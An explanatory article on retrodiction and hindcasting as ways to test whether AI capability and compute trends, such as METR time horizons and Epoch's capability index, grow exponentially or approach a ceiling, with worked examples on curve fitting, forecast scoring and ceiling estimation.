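# Retrodiction as a test of AI capability and compute trends

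## What retrodiction is and which curves it compares

Several measures of artificial intelligence have risen steadily for years, and retrodiction is one way to investigate whether they will keep rising or level off. An analyst fits a trend model to part of the historical record, uses it to estimate the rest, and compares the estimates with what happened. If a curve of unlimited growth matches the withheld years better than an S-shaped curve that flattens out, that might be a reason to expect more growth. The strength of that reason depends mainly on whether growth had begun to slow during the period on record.

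Other fields routinely use retrodiction under other names. Banks backtest their risk models against old market prices. Oceanographers hindcast by feeding a past season's winds into a wave model and checking whether it reproduces the waves that ships and buoys recorded. Trend models of AI are much cruder. Often their only input is the date, so they can only extend a curve, and their results depend heavily on which curve the analyst picked.

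### Fit, hindcast, backcast and forecast

An invented measure has the values 10, 20, 40, 80, 150 and 260 over six years. It doubles every year up to year four, then grows a little more slowly.

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it. The best-fitting exponential curve through all six values (least squares on their logarithms) grows by 93% a year and misses no value by more than 8%. The fitting procedure chose the curve's parameters to keep those misses small. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, warns that the size of such misses does not reliably indicate how large a real forecast's errors will be. To estimate those errors, the analyst needs held-out data, which are known values left out of the fitting and used only to score the prediction.

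A hindcast fits the model to data up to some past date and predicts the later values, which are now known. Suppose the analyst uses only years one to four. The fitted curve doubles exactly every year, so the hindcast for years five and six is 160 and 320. The true values were 150 and 260, so the hindcast is 7% too high in year five and 23% too high in year six, which shows the slowdown that barely affected the in-sample fit.

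A backcast fits the model to recent data and projects it backward to earlier values. *Glossary:Backcasting* (2021), from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, defines it as forecasting backward in time. An exponential fitted to years four to six grows by about 80% a year, and it puts years three, two and one at 45, 25 and 14, when the true values were 40, 20 and 10. The projected values are too high because growth was slower in the later years than in the earlier ones, and the percentage error increases the further back the projection goes.

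| Year | True value | Exponential through all six years | Hindcast from years 1–4 | Backcast from years 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 | | |
| 5 | 150 | 145 | 160 | |
| 6 | 260 | 280 | 320 | |
| 7 | not yet known | 541 (forecast) | | |

Retrodiction means using a fitted model to estimate past values that were not used in the fit. It includes both hindcasts and backcasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses "retrodict" to mean extending a recent trend into earlier years, which is a backcast. Planners use "backcasting" differently, to mean starting from a future they want and working back to the steps that would lead there.

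Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row is a forecast, provided the analyst publishes the figure of 541 before year seven is over. Nobody can then have tuned the curve to the answer. With a hindcast, the analyst has usually seen the later values already, even if the fitting procedure has not. Much of the appeal of retrodiction is that analysts can check the result without waiting, as they must with a forecast.

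### The curves and the axes they are drawn on

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary (linear) axis, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Constant percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, and any change in the percentage changes the slope, which makes growth easy to judge by eye.

A logarithmic axis also makes large misses look small. The hindcast above was 60 units too high in year six. That gap takes up almost a fifth of the chart's height on an ordinary axis from 0 to 320, but less than a twentieth on a logarithmic axis from 10 to 1,000.

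Four curves matter for the arguments about AI. In the formulas, *y* is the measure, *t* is time, and exp(*x*) is the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

| Curve | Formula | On an ordinary axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *y* = *a* exp(*rt*) | Climbs ever more steeply | Straight line |
| Logistic | *y* = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *m*))) | Symmetrical S | Nearly straight, then bends over to a flat line |
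| Gompertz | *y* = *K* exp(−exp(−*g*(*t* − *m*))) | Lopsided S with a long upper half | Bends from the beginning, then flattens |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *c* / (*s* − *t*) | Shoots up toward a vertical line at date *s* | Still curves upward toward that line |

The exponential has two parameters, the starting value *a* at time zero and the growth rate *r*. Its doubling time is constant, at 0.693 divided by *r*. An exponential has no special moment of take-off. On a linear axis it appears to stay flat for years and then rise sharply, but where the rise appears to start depends on how tall the axis is.

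Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838 to describe populations that run short of food or space. It adds a parameter, the ceiling *K*, which is the value at which growth stops. The date *m* is the inflection point, when growth per unit of time is greatest, and on a logistic curve it comes at half the ceiling. The parameter *r* is again a growth rate, but only the initial one, because the rate later is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*). The measure grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, at 90% when it is at 10%, and at half when it reaches the inflection point. The slope on a logarithmic axis has therefore already fallen by half when the curve is steepest on a linear axis.

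The Gompertz curve is older still. Benjamin Gompertz used it in 1825 for human mortality, and by the 1920s forecasters were applying it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017, *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*). It too has a ceiling *K* and an inflection date *m*, but the inflection comes earlier, at 36.8% of the ceiling, so most of the rise comes after it. The parameter *g* determines how fast the growth rate decays. If *g* is 0.2 a year, the growth rate is always about 82% of what it was a year earlier. A Gompertz curve is therefore never exactly exponential, even at the start, though it may look exponential over a short record if *g* is small.

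If an exponential, a logistic and a Gompertz curve all start at 10 and initially grow at 65% a year, and the last two have a ceiling of 1,000, then after four years the exponential reaches 74, the logistic 71 and the Gompertz 51. A forecaster who tests only the logistic as the alternative to exponential growth therefore leaves out an S-curve that diverges from the exponential much sooner.

Unlike the other curves, the hyperbolic curve grows faster than any exponential. In its formula, *c* sets the scale and *s* is the date at which the value becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For example, if *s* is ten years away, the measure doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter. Most quantities can't become infinite, so the trend must break before *s*. Kwa and colleagues point to an exception, since an AI able to do every task that human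 experts can, at the required success rate, would by definition have an infinite score on their measure.

### Four measures of AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an input, so a developer can use more of it and still get a disappointing model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a capability score that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests). The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. The units are arbitrary, and there is no maximum score. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a later model, GPT-5, at 150.

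A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can manage, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long the system works on its own.

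Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing progress between developers using perplexity, which is the same information in another form. Lower values are better, so the feature to look for in this curve is a floor.

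Both ECI and the time horizon use a logistic curve in their construction. METR, for example, fits one to each system's success rate against task length, and the system's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This fit has no bearing on whether the time horizon itself follows a logistic, an exponential or some other curve over calendar time.

### Whether a trend will hold, and whether it has a ceiling

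People who ask whether an AI trend "will continue" may want to know whether it will hold for the next year or two, which matters for a budget or a product plan. Or they may want to know whether it has a ceiling, and where. These questions can have different answers, since a trend can hold for the next two years and still level off later.

Suppose a measure has been doubling every year and is now at a thousandth of its logistic ceiling. In two years, an exponential with no limit would put it at 4 times its present value, and the logistic at 3.99 times. No real measurement could tell those apart. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are 32,768 and 970. The exponential would therefore work well for a two-year plan, but the plan's success would not prove that there was no ceiling. Estimating the ceiling from the early years is also unreliable because, as METR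 warns, tiny differences in such data can produce wildly different ceilings.

A trend break, a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes, can also occur without a ceiling. If a measure goes from doubling every year to doubling every two years, the two-year forecast is off by a factor of two, but growth is still exponential and unlimited. Kwa and colleagues discuss such changes for time horizons. Limits on the supply of computing could slow their growth, while automating AI research could speed it up.

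Some ceilings are also just features of the scale. Scores on ordinary benchmarks cannot exceed 100%, whereas ECI and time horizons have no upper limit, so the same progress can look bounded on one scale and unbounded on another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about the time horizon, which can rise without limit as the error rate per step shrinks toward zero.

Retrodiction can distinguish exponential from logistic growth when the ceiling is close. A measure on the same logistic curve, but at a quarter of its ceiling, would have grown by 75% over the past year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would roughly triple in the next two years, but on the logistic curve it would reach only 2.3 times its present value. With reasonably clean data, two held-out years would be enough to detect the difference.

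## How a hindcast is run and scored

A single hindcast can mislead because its result depends heavily on where the analyst cuts the record. If an outlier or sudden jump falls near the cut, a poor model may beat a better one by chance, according to documentation from the R Project for Statistical Computing. To reduce this risk, analysts usually repeat the hindcast from a series of cut-off dates (rolling origins) and average the errors.

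Before Tashman (2000) reviewed out-of-sample tests (tests on held-out data), researchers had considered which series to forecast and how to measure error, but had not formally analysed the design of the test, so their studies were hard to replicate or compare. For a single series, Tashman advised rolling the cut-off forward, re-estimating the model each time and using several test periods. Few forecasting programs could do this adequately in 2000, least of all general statistics packages and spreadsheet add-ins.

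### The procedure

1. Collect the data as they stood at the cut-off date.
2. Choose the scale for fitting the curves and measuring the errors.
3. Set a minimum training window, which is the shortest stretch of data that the curves must forecast from.
4. Fit every candidate curve to that window.
5. Predict all the later values.
6. Record each error, and how far ahead the forecast was.
7. Extend the window by one observation and repeat from step 4 until no later values remain.
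8. Average the errors at each forecast distance.

This example again uses the invented series 10, 20, 40, 80, 150, 260, with a minimum window of three years and three candidate models. The first is the exponential, fitted to the logarithms as before. The second adds a bend, ln *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², where a negative *c* means that growth is slowing. It eventually turns down instead of levelling off at a ceiling, but over a short record it is a reasonable approximation to an S-curve. The third is a simple baseline, the random walk with drift, which starts from the latest value and applies the average growth rate so far.

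| Data used | Forecast for year 4 (true value 80) | Forecast for year 5 (true value 150) | Forecast for year 6 (true value 260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Years 1–4 | | 160 | 320 |
| Years 1–5 | | | Exponential 304, curve with a bend 285, random walk 295 |

The measure doubled exactly until year four, so all three candidates make the same forecasts until the window includes year five. The exponential misses by an average of 8% one year ahead, 15% two years ahead and 23% three years ahead. One year ahead, the random walk misses by an average of 7% and the bending curve by 5%. All three tie at two and three years ahead.

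Analysts rarely carry out the first step properly. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, complains that economists usually run these tests on the latest revised figures, which nobody had at the time. This is harmless for share prices, which aren't revised, but matters a great deal for most macroeconomic data. AI measures are more like macroeconomic data. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so results from new models can shift an old model's score. METR only introduced time horizons in 2025, so any hindcast of them starting from 2023 has to use scores that did not exist then.

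Three years is also too short a minimum window for real data. A curve with three parameters can usually pass exactly through three values, so any noise in them carries into the forecast. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, require 20 years of data before their first forecast of the water level of Lake Huron. AI records are too short for that, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which applies this procedure to eight curves, uses a minimum of four or five data points. A longer minimum gives steadier fits but leaves fewer forecasts to score.

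### Choices that can change the winner

Measuring error in logarithms instead of raw units can by itself reverse a result. Suppose the two held-out values are 10 and 1,000. Curve A predicts 20 and 1,050, while curve B predicts 11 and 1,100. Curve A has the lower average error in raw units, but curve B has the lower average error in logarithms.

| | Miss on the 10 | Miss on the 1,000 | Sum of squared errors, raw units | Sum of squared errors, natural logarithms |
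|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 10 (100%) | 50 (5%) | 2,600 | 0.483 |
| Curve B | 1 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 10,001 | 0.018 |

Curve A scores much better in raw units, even though its forecast for the small value was double the truth. The large value supplies 96% of A's total error and practically all of B's, so the small one hardly counts. In logarithms, where equal percentage misses count about equally, B scores much better. On a series that has grown a thousandfold, scoring in raw units therefore mostly judges the curves on the last few values. That may suit somebody whose costs depend on the absolute miss, such as a utility planning power stations, but it is a poor way to compare the shapes of growth curves. Logarithms don't suit ECI scores, which have no natural zero, so a ratio of two scores is meaningless. Those errors are better measured in ECI points.

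The training window can expand, as in the example, or keep a fixed length and drop its oldest value whenever it gains a new one. A fixed window adapts faster when growth changes. Fitted to years three to five only, the exponential's forecast for year six falls from 304 to 294, closer to the true 260. But a fixed window uses less data, so its estimates are noisier if growth has not changed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the effect of window length on forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for most forecasts to make as many forecasts as possible. When they tried longer windows, up to 17 years, the errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology's rate of improvement were constant.

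For AI, the analyst also has to decide which models to include. Including every model mixes the frontier with small, cheap systems not meant to set records, so the trend depends partly on how many small models companies release. The common alternative is to keep only models that beat all earlier ones. This makes a ceiling hard to detect, because if progress stalls, there are no new records and so no data points that count against the exponential. One solution is to record the best score so far for each day, so that a long plateau shows up as a growing error in the exponential's predictions. Epoch AI ran its comparison on record-setters, on major named releases and on daily values to check that the choice did not determine the result.

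Forecast distance matters because the curve that is most accurate three months ahead may not be the most accurate two years ahead. *Sliding simulation*, a paper on choosing models by their out-of-sample accuracy, describes a method that takes advantage of this by selecting a separate model for each distance. The method beat the best entry in the M-Competition, a well-known forecasting contest, by a large margin. Longer distances are more relevant to a question about ceilings, but they also have the fewest forecasts. With 25 observations and cut-offs from the 17th to the 24th, an analyst gets eight forecasts one step ahead but only six forecasts three steps ahead.

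Finally, a curve needs something to beat. Predicting no change would be too easy a baseline for a measure that has risen for years, so the random walk with drift is a better one. Farmer and Lafond write it in logarithms. If *y* is now the logarithm of the measure, the forecast τ years after date *t* is

*y*(*t*) + τ × [*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *m*)] / *m*,

where *m* is the number of yearly changes in the window. The values between the first and last cancel out, so the growth rate depends on those two alone. A fitted exponential uses all the values, and its forecast starts from the fitted line rather than from the latest observation. If a new model lands far above the trend, extending the fitted line amounts to assuming that the jump was a fluke, while the random walk keeps the jump and grows from there. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short distances,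 and they derived a formula for how its errors grow as shocks accumulate. If a logistic curve can't beat this baseline, estimating its ceiling has not improved the forecasts.

### Why overlapping forecasts count for less

The example has six forecasts but only three held-out values, and half of the forecasts are for year six, so one unusual year can distort three results. Real hindcasts have the same problem on a larger scale. An analyst with four years of monthly data to score can make 37 forecasts a year ahead, one from each month that has a full year after it, but only four of them can cover years that don't overlap. The forecasts from January and February have eleven months in common, so if one is too high, the other probably is too.

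The same problem arises in studies of stock returns over long periods. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, conclude that overlapping periods provide "only marginal benefit" over the few separate ones, and that the usual adjustments have greatly overstated the statistical significance of the results. Bürkner and colleagues suggest using only every *M*th forecast when estimating the uncertainty of forecasts *M* steps ahead. This removes the overlap in the periods predicted but not in the training data, where it is large if the window expands, because each new fit reuses all the data from the previous one.

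Adding series helps more than adding cut-off dates, provided no single series dominates. Farmer and Lafond could make 8,212 forecasts from their 53 technologies. The number of forecasts from a series grows roughly with the square of its length, so by their formula one 79-year series on American milk supplies 2,701, about a third of the total. Giving each technology equal weight did not change their results qualitatively. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which uses the same hindcasting method, warns that the errors for any single technology are not independent.

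To deal with the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated artificial histories from their model, as long and as noisy as the real ones, and ran the full hindcast on each. The simulated errors overlap in the same way as the real errors, so their spread shows how much the results could differ by chance. The same method would work for comparing two AI curves. The analyst would simulate many histories in which growth is exponential, run the hindcast on each, and count how often the logistic curve predicts better than the exponential by at least the margin seen in the real data.

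### Judging whether a lead is luck

A curve with a smaller average error than another may be, in Diebold's words, "truly superior or merely lucky". In the test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, the analyst subtracts one curve's squared error from the other's for each held-out value, which removes much of the error they share. The average of these differences, divided by its standard error, should be near zero if the curves are equally accurate. As a rule of thumb, a ratio beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to luck. The standard error has to allow for correlation between successive errors, or that correlation will inflate the ratio.

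In the example, the exponential and the bending curve make identical one-year forecasts for years four and five, so their differences are zero, zero and some positive number. The ratio for three such values is always 1, however badly the exponential does in year six. The bending curve's lead comes from a single observation, which isn't enough to show that the lead is reliable.

The test also assumes that the differences have a stable average over time. This is doubtful when an exponential is compared with a curve that levels off, because the two will be nearly equal for years and then diverge. The average then depends mostly on how much of the record comes after the bend, so it helps to plot the differences by date as well.

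A cruder check is to drop one observation at a time and see whether the winner changes. In the example, the lead disappears without year six. This check suits AI records because a single surprising release can make up much of the evidence. Epoch AI used a version of it to decide which curves were close to the best, but noted that it is not a formal test.

### AIC, BIC and leave-one-out

Other methods compare curves without holding back the end of the record. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria fit each curve to all the data and then add a penalty for its parameters:

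AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *T* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *T* the number of observations, and *L* the likelihood, which is how probable the data are according to the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. Both scores penalise parameters because adding one nearly always improves the fit, whether or not it reflects anything real. BIC penalises them more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more observations.

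On the six invented values, adding the bend lowers both scores by more than nine points, which is normally strong evidence for it. The scores fall because the exponential is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. All six values contribute to that pattern, whereas only one hindcast revealed any difference between the curves. With so few values the evidence is still shaky, and the standard small-sample correction to AIC would favor the exponential instead.

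Forecasters disagree about how far to trust such scores. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), a set of 32 principles, advises against choosing a time-series model by its in-sample fit. Diebold argues that AIC and BIC correct in-sample fit in the right way and are usually better than hindcasts for choosing between models, because they don't discard data. He thinks hindcasts are mainly useful for learning when and why a model predicted well, for example whether it did well in recessions but not in booms.

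Leave-one-out cross-validation holds back only one value at a time. The analyst removes a value, fits the curve to the others, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every value. When the exponential predicts years two to five of the example this way, it misses by only 1% to 7%, because it has data on both sides of the gap. It misses year six by 17%. Year six is the only one of the six tests that predicts the future, and it gives the same result as the last hindcast.

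Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, describe leave-one-out on a time series as essentially a test of interpolation. They also note that AIC gives the same result as leave-one-out in large samples of independent observations, but that this reasoning does not generally carry over to dependent data such as time series. In Bürkner and colleagues' simulations of 200-observation series, leave-one-out overstated the accuracy of one-step forecasts for every type of series except a constant one, and most of all for series with a trend. It did the same for the Lake Huron data, scoring −88.9 against −93.5 for a proper hindcast (higher is better). AI measures have strong trends, so a good leave-one-out score is weak evidence that a curve can be extended.

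### The case for in-sample tests

Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, dispute the common assumption that a result which holds only in-sample is probably spurious. They study whether one variable, such as a stock's dividend yield, helps to predict another. In-sample tests find such relationships more often than out-of-sample tests do, and Inoue and Kilian think the main reason is that in-sample tests have more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real relationship. An out-of-sample test has less data to work with because it splits the sample.

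The earlier working paper by Inoue and Kilian (2002) supports this with simulations. When the researcher had tried only one predictor, the in-sample tests had more power than the out-of-sample tests at every setting. When the researcher had chosen between two predictors, and the tests allowed for that, a one-sided in-sample test still always had more power, but a two-sided in-sample test sometimes had more power than a rolling hindcast and sometimes less.

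Inoue and Kilian also deny that hindcasts protect against data mining, the practice of trying many models and reporting the one that works. After a hindcast, the researcher knows how each model performed on the held-out data and can try another. Data mining can also happen unintentionally, when several researchers try different models and journals publish the successes.

In *Comment* (2015), a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann agree that data mining can produce false discoveries in a hindcast, but show that this takes much more searching than it does in-sample. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and searched for predictors that appeared to beat a model with no predictors. In-sample, the rate of false discoveries rose from 5% to more than 70% as the pool grew to 25 predictors. Out of sample, a researcher using four predictors at a time would have to try 4,845 models to have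 the 5% chance of a false discovery that a single model has in-sample. The extra parameters fit noise in the training data, which makes the forecasts worse, so a complicated model seldom beats a simpler one out of sample by chance.

This protection weakens when the researcher also tries different test designs. Hansen and Timmermann report that choosing the most favourable sample split can more than quadruple a 5% rate of false discoveries. Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, warn of the same danger with window length and propose tests that cover a wide range of lengths at once. An AI analyst who can choose between two error scales, two kinds of window, two sets of models and five forecast distances has 40 possible versions of the same hindcast. The safest course is to choose the main version in advance and publish the others alongside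 it.

Inoue and Kilian's results on power don't apply directly to growth curves, because their proofs assume predictors whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A steadily rising trend violates that assumption. They also distinguish between detecting a relationship and choosing the better forecasting model, and they suggest that out-of-sample tests may have advantages when the models are wrong or the process changes gradually. Both conditions probably hold for AI trends. Still, holding out data from a short record reduces a test's power. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting in-sample and out-of-sample results together. They add that good predictions of held-out data are more likely to be due to luck if the model fits the training data poorly.

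## Why data from before the bend cannot reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve far below its ceiling hardly differs from an exponential, and the logistic formula gives the size of the difference. If the data cover only that early stretch, no test design can tell the two apart.

### The gap between the curves

Another way to write the logistic curve is

*y* = *K* exp(*u*) / (1 + exp(*u*)), where *u* = *r*(*t* − *m*).

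Long before the inflection point, exp(*u*) is close to zero, so the denominator is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly *K* exp(*u*). This is an exponential with growth rate *r*, and it is the one that the logistic matches at the start. Dividing the logistic by it leaves 1 / (1 + exp(*u*)). If *f* is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, *y*/*K*, then 1 − *f* is also equal to 1 / (1 + exp(*u*)). The natural logarithm of the logistic therefore lies below that of the matching exponential by exactly

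−ln(1 − *f*).

The growth rate, the date and the height of the ceiling have all dropped out. Only the fraction matters.

| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Gap in natural logarithms | Matching exponential is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 11% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 100% |
| 75% | 1.39 | 300% |

Measurement error can easily hide gaps of this size. METR (2026) puts the usual error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. A system could be halfway to a ceiling and its error bar would still reach the exponential curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.2 times the estimate, and a logistic doesn't fall that far below its matching exponential until it reaches 76% of its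 ceiling.

A trend fitted to many systems is more precise than the estimate for any one system. METR also notes that the errors of different systems are correlated, so comparisons between systems are somewhat more accurate than you would expect from their separate error bars. But some errors don't average out. Most of METR's longer tasks have no timed human attempts, only estimates of how long a person would need. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, they distort the recent end of the trend, where a bend would appear.

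### A hindcast that stops before the bend

The analyst doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one, which makes the gap smaller still. The table compares an invented logistic series with an exponential fitted to the logarithms of its first four values. The series has a ceiling of 100, and the ratio of the growth achieved to the growth remaining, *y* / (100 − *y*), starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, so the inflection point falls between years six and seven.

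| Year | True value | Fitted exponential | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.98 | +1% |
| 2 | 3.85 | 3.81 | −1% |
| 3 | 7.41 | 7.29 | −2% |
| 4 | 13.8 | 14.0 | +1% |
| 5 | 24.2 | 26.8 | +11% |
| 6 | 39.0 | 51.4 | +32% |
| 7 | 56.1 | 98.5 | +76% |
| 8 | 71.9 | 188.9 | +163% |

By year four the matching exponential is 16% too high, but the fitted one is only 1% too high. The fitted exponential grows 92% a year instead of the initial 100%, and this lower slope hides most of the early curvature. It also makes the forecasts look better. In year five the fitted exponential is 11% too high, compared with 32% for the matching one.

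Suppose an analyst in year four wants to know whether growth is exponential. The only possible hindcast uses the first three values to predict the fourth, and it misses by 5%. Most people would count that as a success for the exponential. But the exponential fitted in year four predicts more than two and a half times the true value for year eight.

Noise further delays detection of the ceiling. If every value has an independent random error of about 10%, the standard error of a forecast from the first four values is 0.16 in logarithms for year five and rises to 0.27 for year eight, counting error in both the fitted line and the new value. The exponential forecast is first off by more than two standard errors in year seven, just after the inflection point. With errors as large as METR's, it is off by only about one standard error even in year eight, when the curve has reached 72% of the ceiling.

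More measurements over the same four years would reduce the error but would not widen the gap between the two curves. Enough extremely precise data could in principle reveal the slight early curvature of a true logistic, but in practice the hindcast separates the curves only when the held-out years reach the bend.

### Ceilings estimated from early data

An analyst can also work the other way round, by fitting a logistic and reading off its ceiling. On a logistic curve, 1/*y* falls toward 1/*K* by a constant factor each year, so three exact, equally spaced values are enough to determine the ceiling. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the reciprocals of those values, then

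1/*K* = (*z*₁*z*₃ − *z*₂²) / (*z*₁ + *z*₃ − 2*z*₂).

For years two to four of the example, the numerator of this fraction is 0.018850 − 0.018225. These numbers are nearly equal, so a slight error in one value can double the difference, halve it or turn it negative. The next table shows how the calculated ceiling changes when only the last of the three values is changed, first with data from before the bend and then with data that spans it.

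| Error in the last value | Ceiling from years 2–4 | Ceiling from years 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 41 | 80 |
| −2% | 63 | 90 |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| +2% | 239 | 113 |
| +5% | No ceiling | 147 |

An error of 2% can lower the early estimate to 63 or raise it to 239, depending on its direction. An error of +5% removes the ceiling, because the curve through the three values then grows faster than an exponential. The same errors change the estimate far less once the data span the inflection point.

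*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a general study of fitting methods, reports the same pattern for logistic population growth. Observations from only the early and middle periods left an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. However, they gave tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting population than the same number of observations spread over the whole curve.

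This instability is one of METR's two reasons for not fitting a logistic to its time horizons. The other is that METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, which it says makes a logistic a poor fit. The second reason is weaker because the lack of a slowdown rules out a nearby ceiling but not a distant one.

### Why the estimates tend to be too low

Ceilings fitted to early data are usually too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted many thousands of logistic curves, warns that the fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. The table above suggests one reason. Errors in one direction produce a low ceiling, while errors in the other produce an enormous ceiling or none, and an analyst looking for a ceiling may discard fits of the second kind as failures.

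Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe the same bias as a tendency to put the inflection point close to the present, which on a logistic implies a ceiling of about twice the current value. They simulated a disease outbreak and refitted a logistic as cases came in. The estimated inflection date moved forward with the forecast date until the real inflection, around day 20. When Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they likewise got an inflection point only months in the past, in June 2025.

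"Peak oil" forecasts show this bias outside a simulation. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Since then, Sandberg and colleagues write, forecasters have kept predicting that world production would soon peak, while it has gone on rising. Oil is well suited to such forecasts, since the data are plentiful and the amount in the ground is known to be finite.

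Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, at least where resistance to growth increases steadily with the measure. Modis fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent values more weight. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the error he should have expected.

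That expected error came from a simulation study by Modis and Alain Debecker, who fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data, varying the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb based on the results. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each value is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article restates the rule with 95% confidence.

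The rule is encouraging for a product whose sales have already peaked, but it is hard to use before then. To know that the data cover half of the range, the analyst must already know the ceiling. Using the fitted ceiling instead is circular. Fitted ceilings tend to be about twice the current value, so a curve in its early stages can easily appear half complete. The artificial data were also generated from logistic curves, so the 20% figure accounts for noise but not for the possibility that growth follows some other curve.

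### Growth that isn't logistic

That possibility matters a great deal, because it determines whether early data contain any information about the ceiling at all. Sandberg and colleagues write the growth of an S-shaped curve as

growth per unit of time = *k* × *H*(*y*) × *y*,

where *k* is the initial growth rate and *H* is a damping function, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic, *H* is 1 − *y*/*K*, so damping begins immediately and increases in proportion to *y*. They compare this with a process in which *H* stays at exactly 1 until *y* reaches half the ceiling and only then declines. Such a process is a perfect exponential for the whole of its first half. Infinitely many measurements without any error would not distinguish a ceiling of 2 from a ceiling of 5 as long as *y* stayed below 1.

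The Gompertz curve is at the other extreme, since its growth rate halves between 1% and 10% of the ceiling. A hindcast can therefore reject a nearby Gompertz ceiling much sooner than a nearby logistic one. But it can't determine which of these curves the process would follow, so a precise ceiling from a logistic fit to early data mostly reflects the decision to fit a logistic.

Early data may not reveal a ceiling if the people or tasks that come first differ from those that come later. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population divided into a group of 10% and a group of 90%. The epidemics had different immunity levels and incubation periods. Their case counts were identical for 18 days and then diverged strongly, so a forecaster using only the early counts would have made the same prediction for both. New technologies can have the same problem if the enthusiasts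 who buy first are unlike the majority who might buy later.

### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Even a slowdown that is already visible may not reveal a ceiling. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) showed this with the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Its model divided the population into the standard susceptible, infected and removed groups, and added a group in lockdown who could not catch the disease. People moved in and out of lockdown at rates estimated from the data.

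The model was fitted to the number of active cases from March 1 to March 29, 2020, when growth was slowing after schools closed on March 11. The fit was good, but the 95% range of forecasts ran from the epidemic flattening to continued exponential growth at a lower rate. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would cause a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow the spread.

Cases peaked around April 18, but the 26% estimate may still have been right. An event with that probability happens about one time in four, and Spain had tightened its lockdown on March 30, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues think the tightening may have played an important part. The example still shows how little forecasters could conclude from a month of data, even with a model of how the disease spread.

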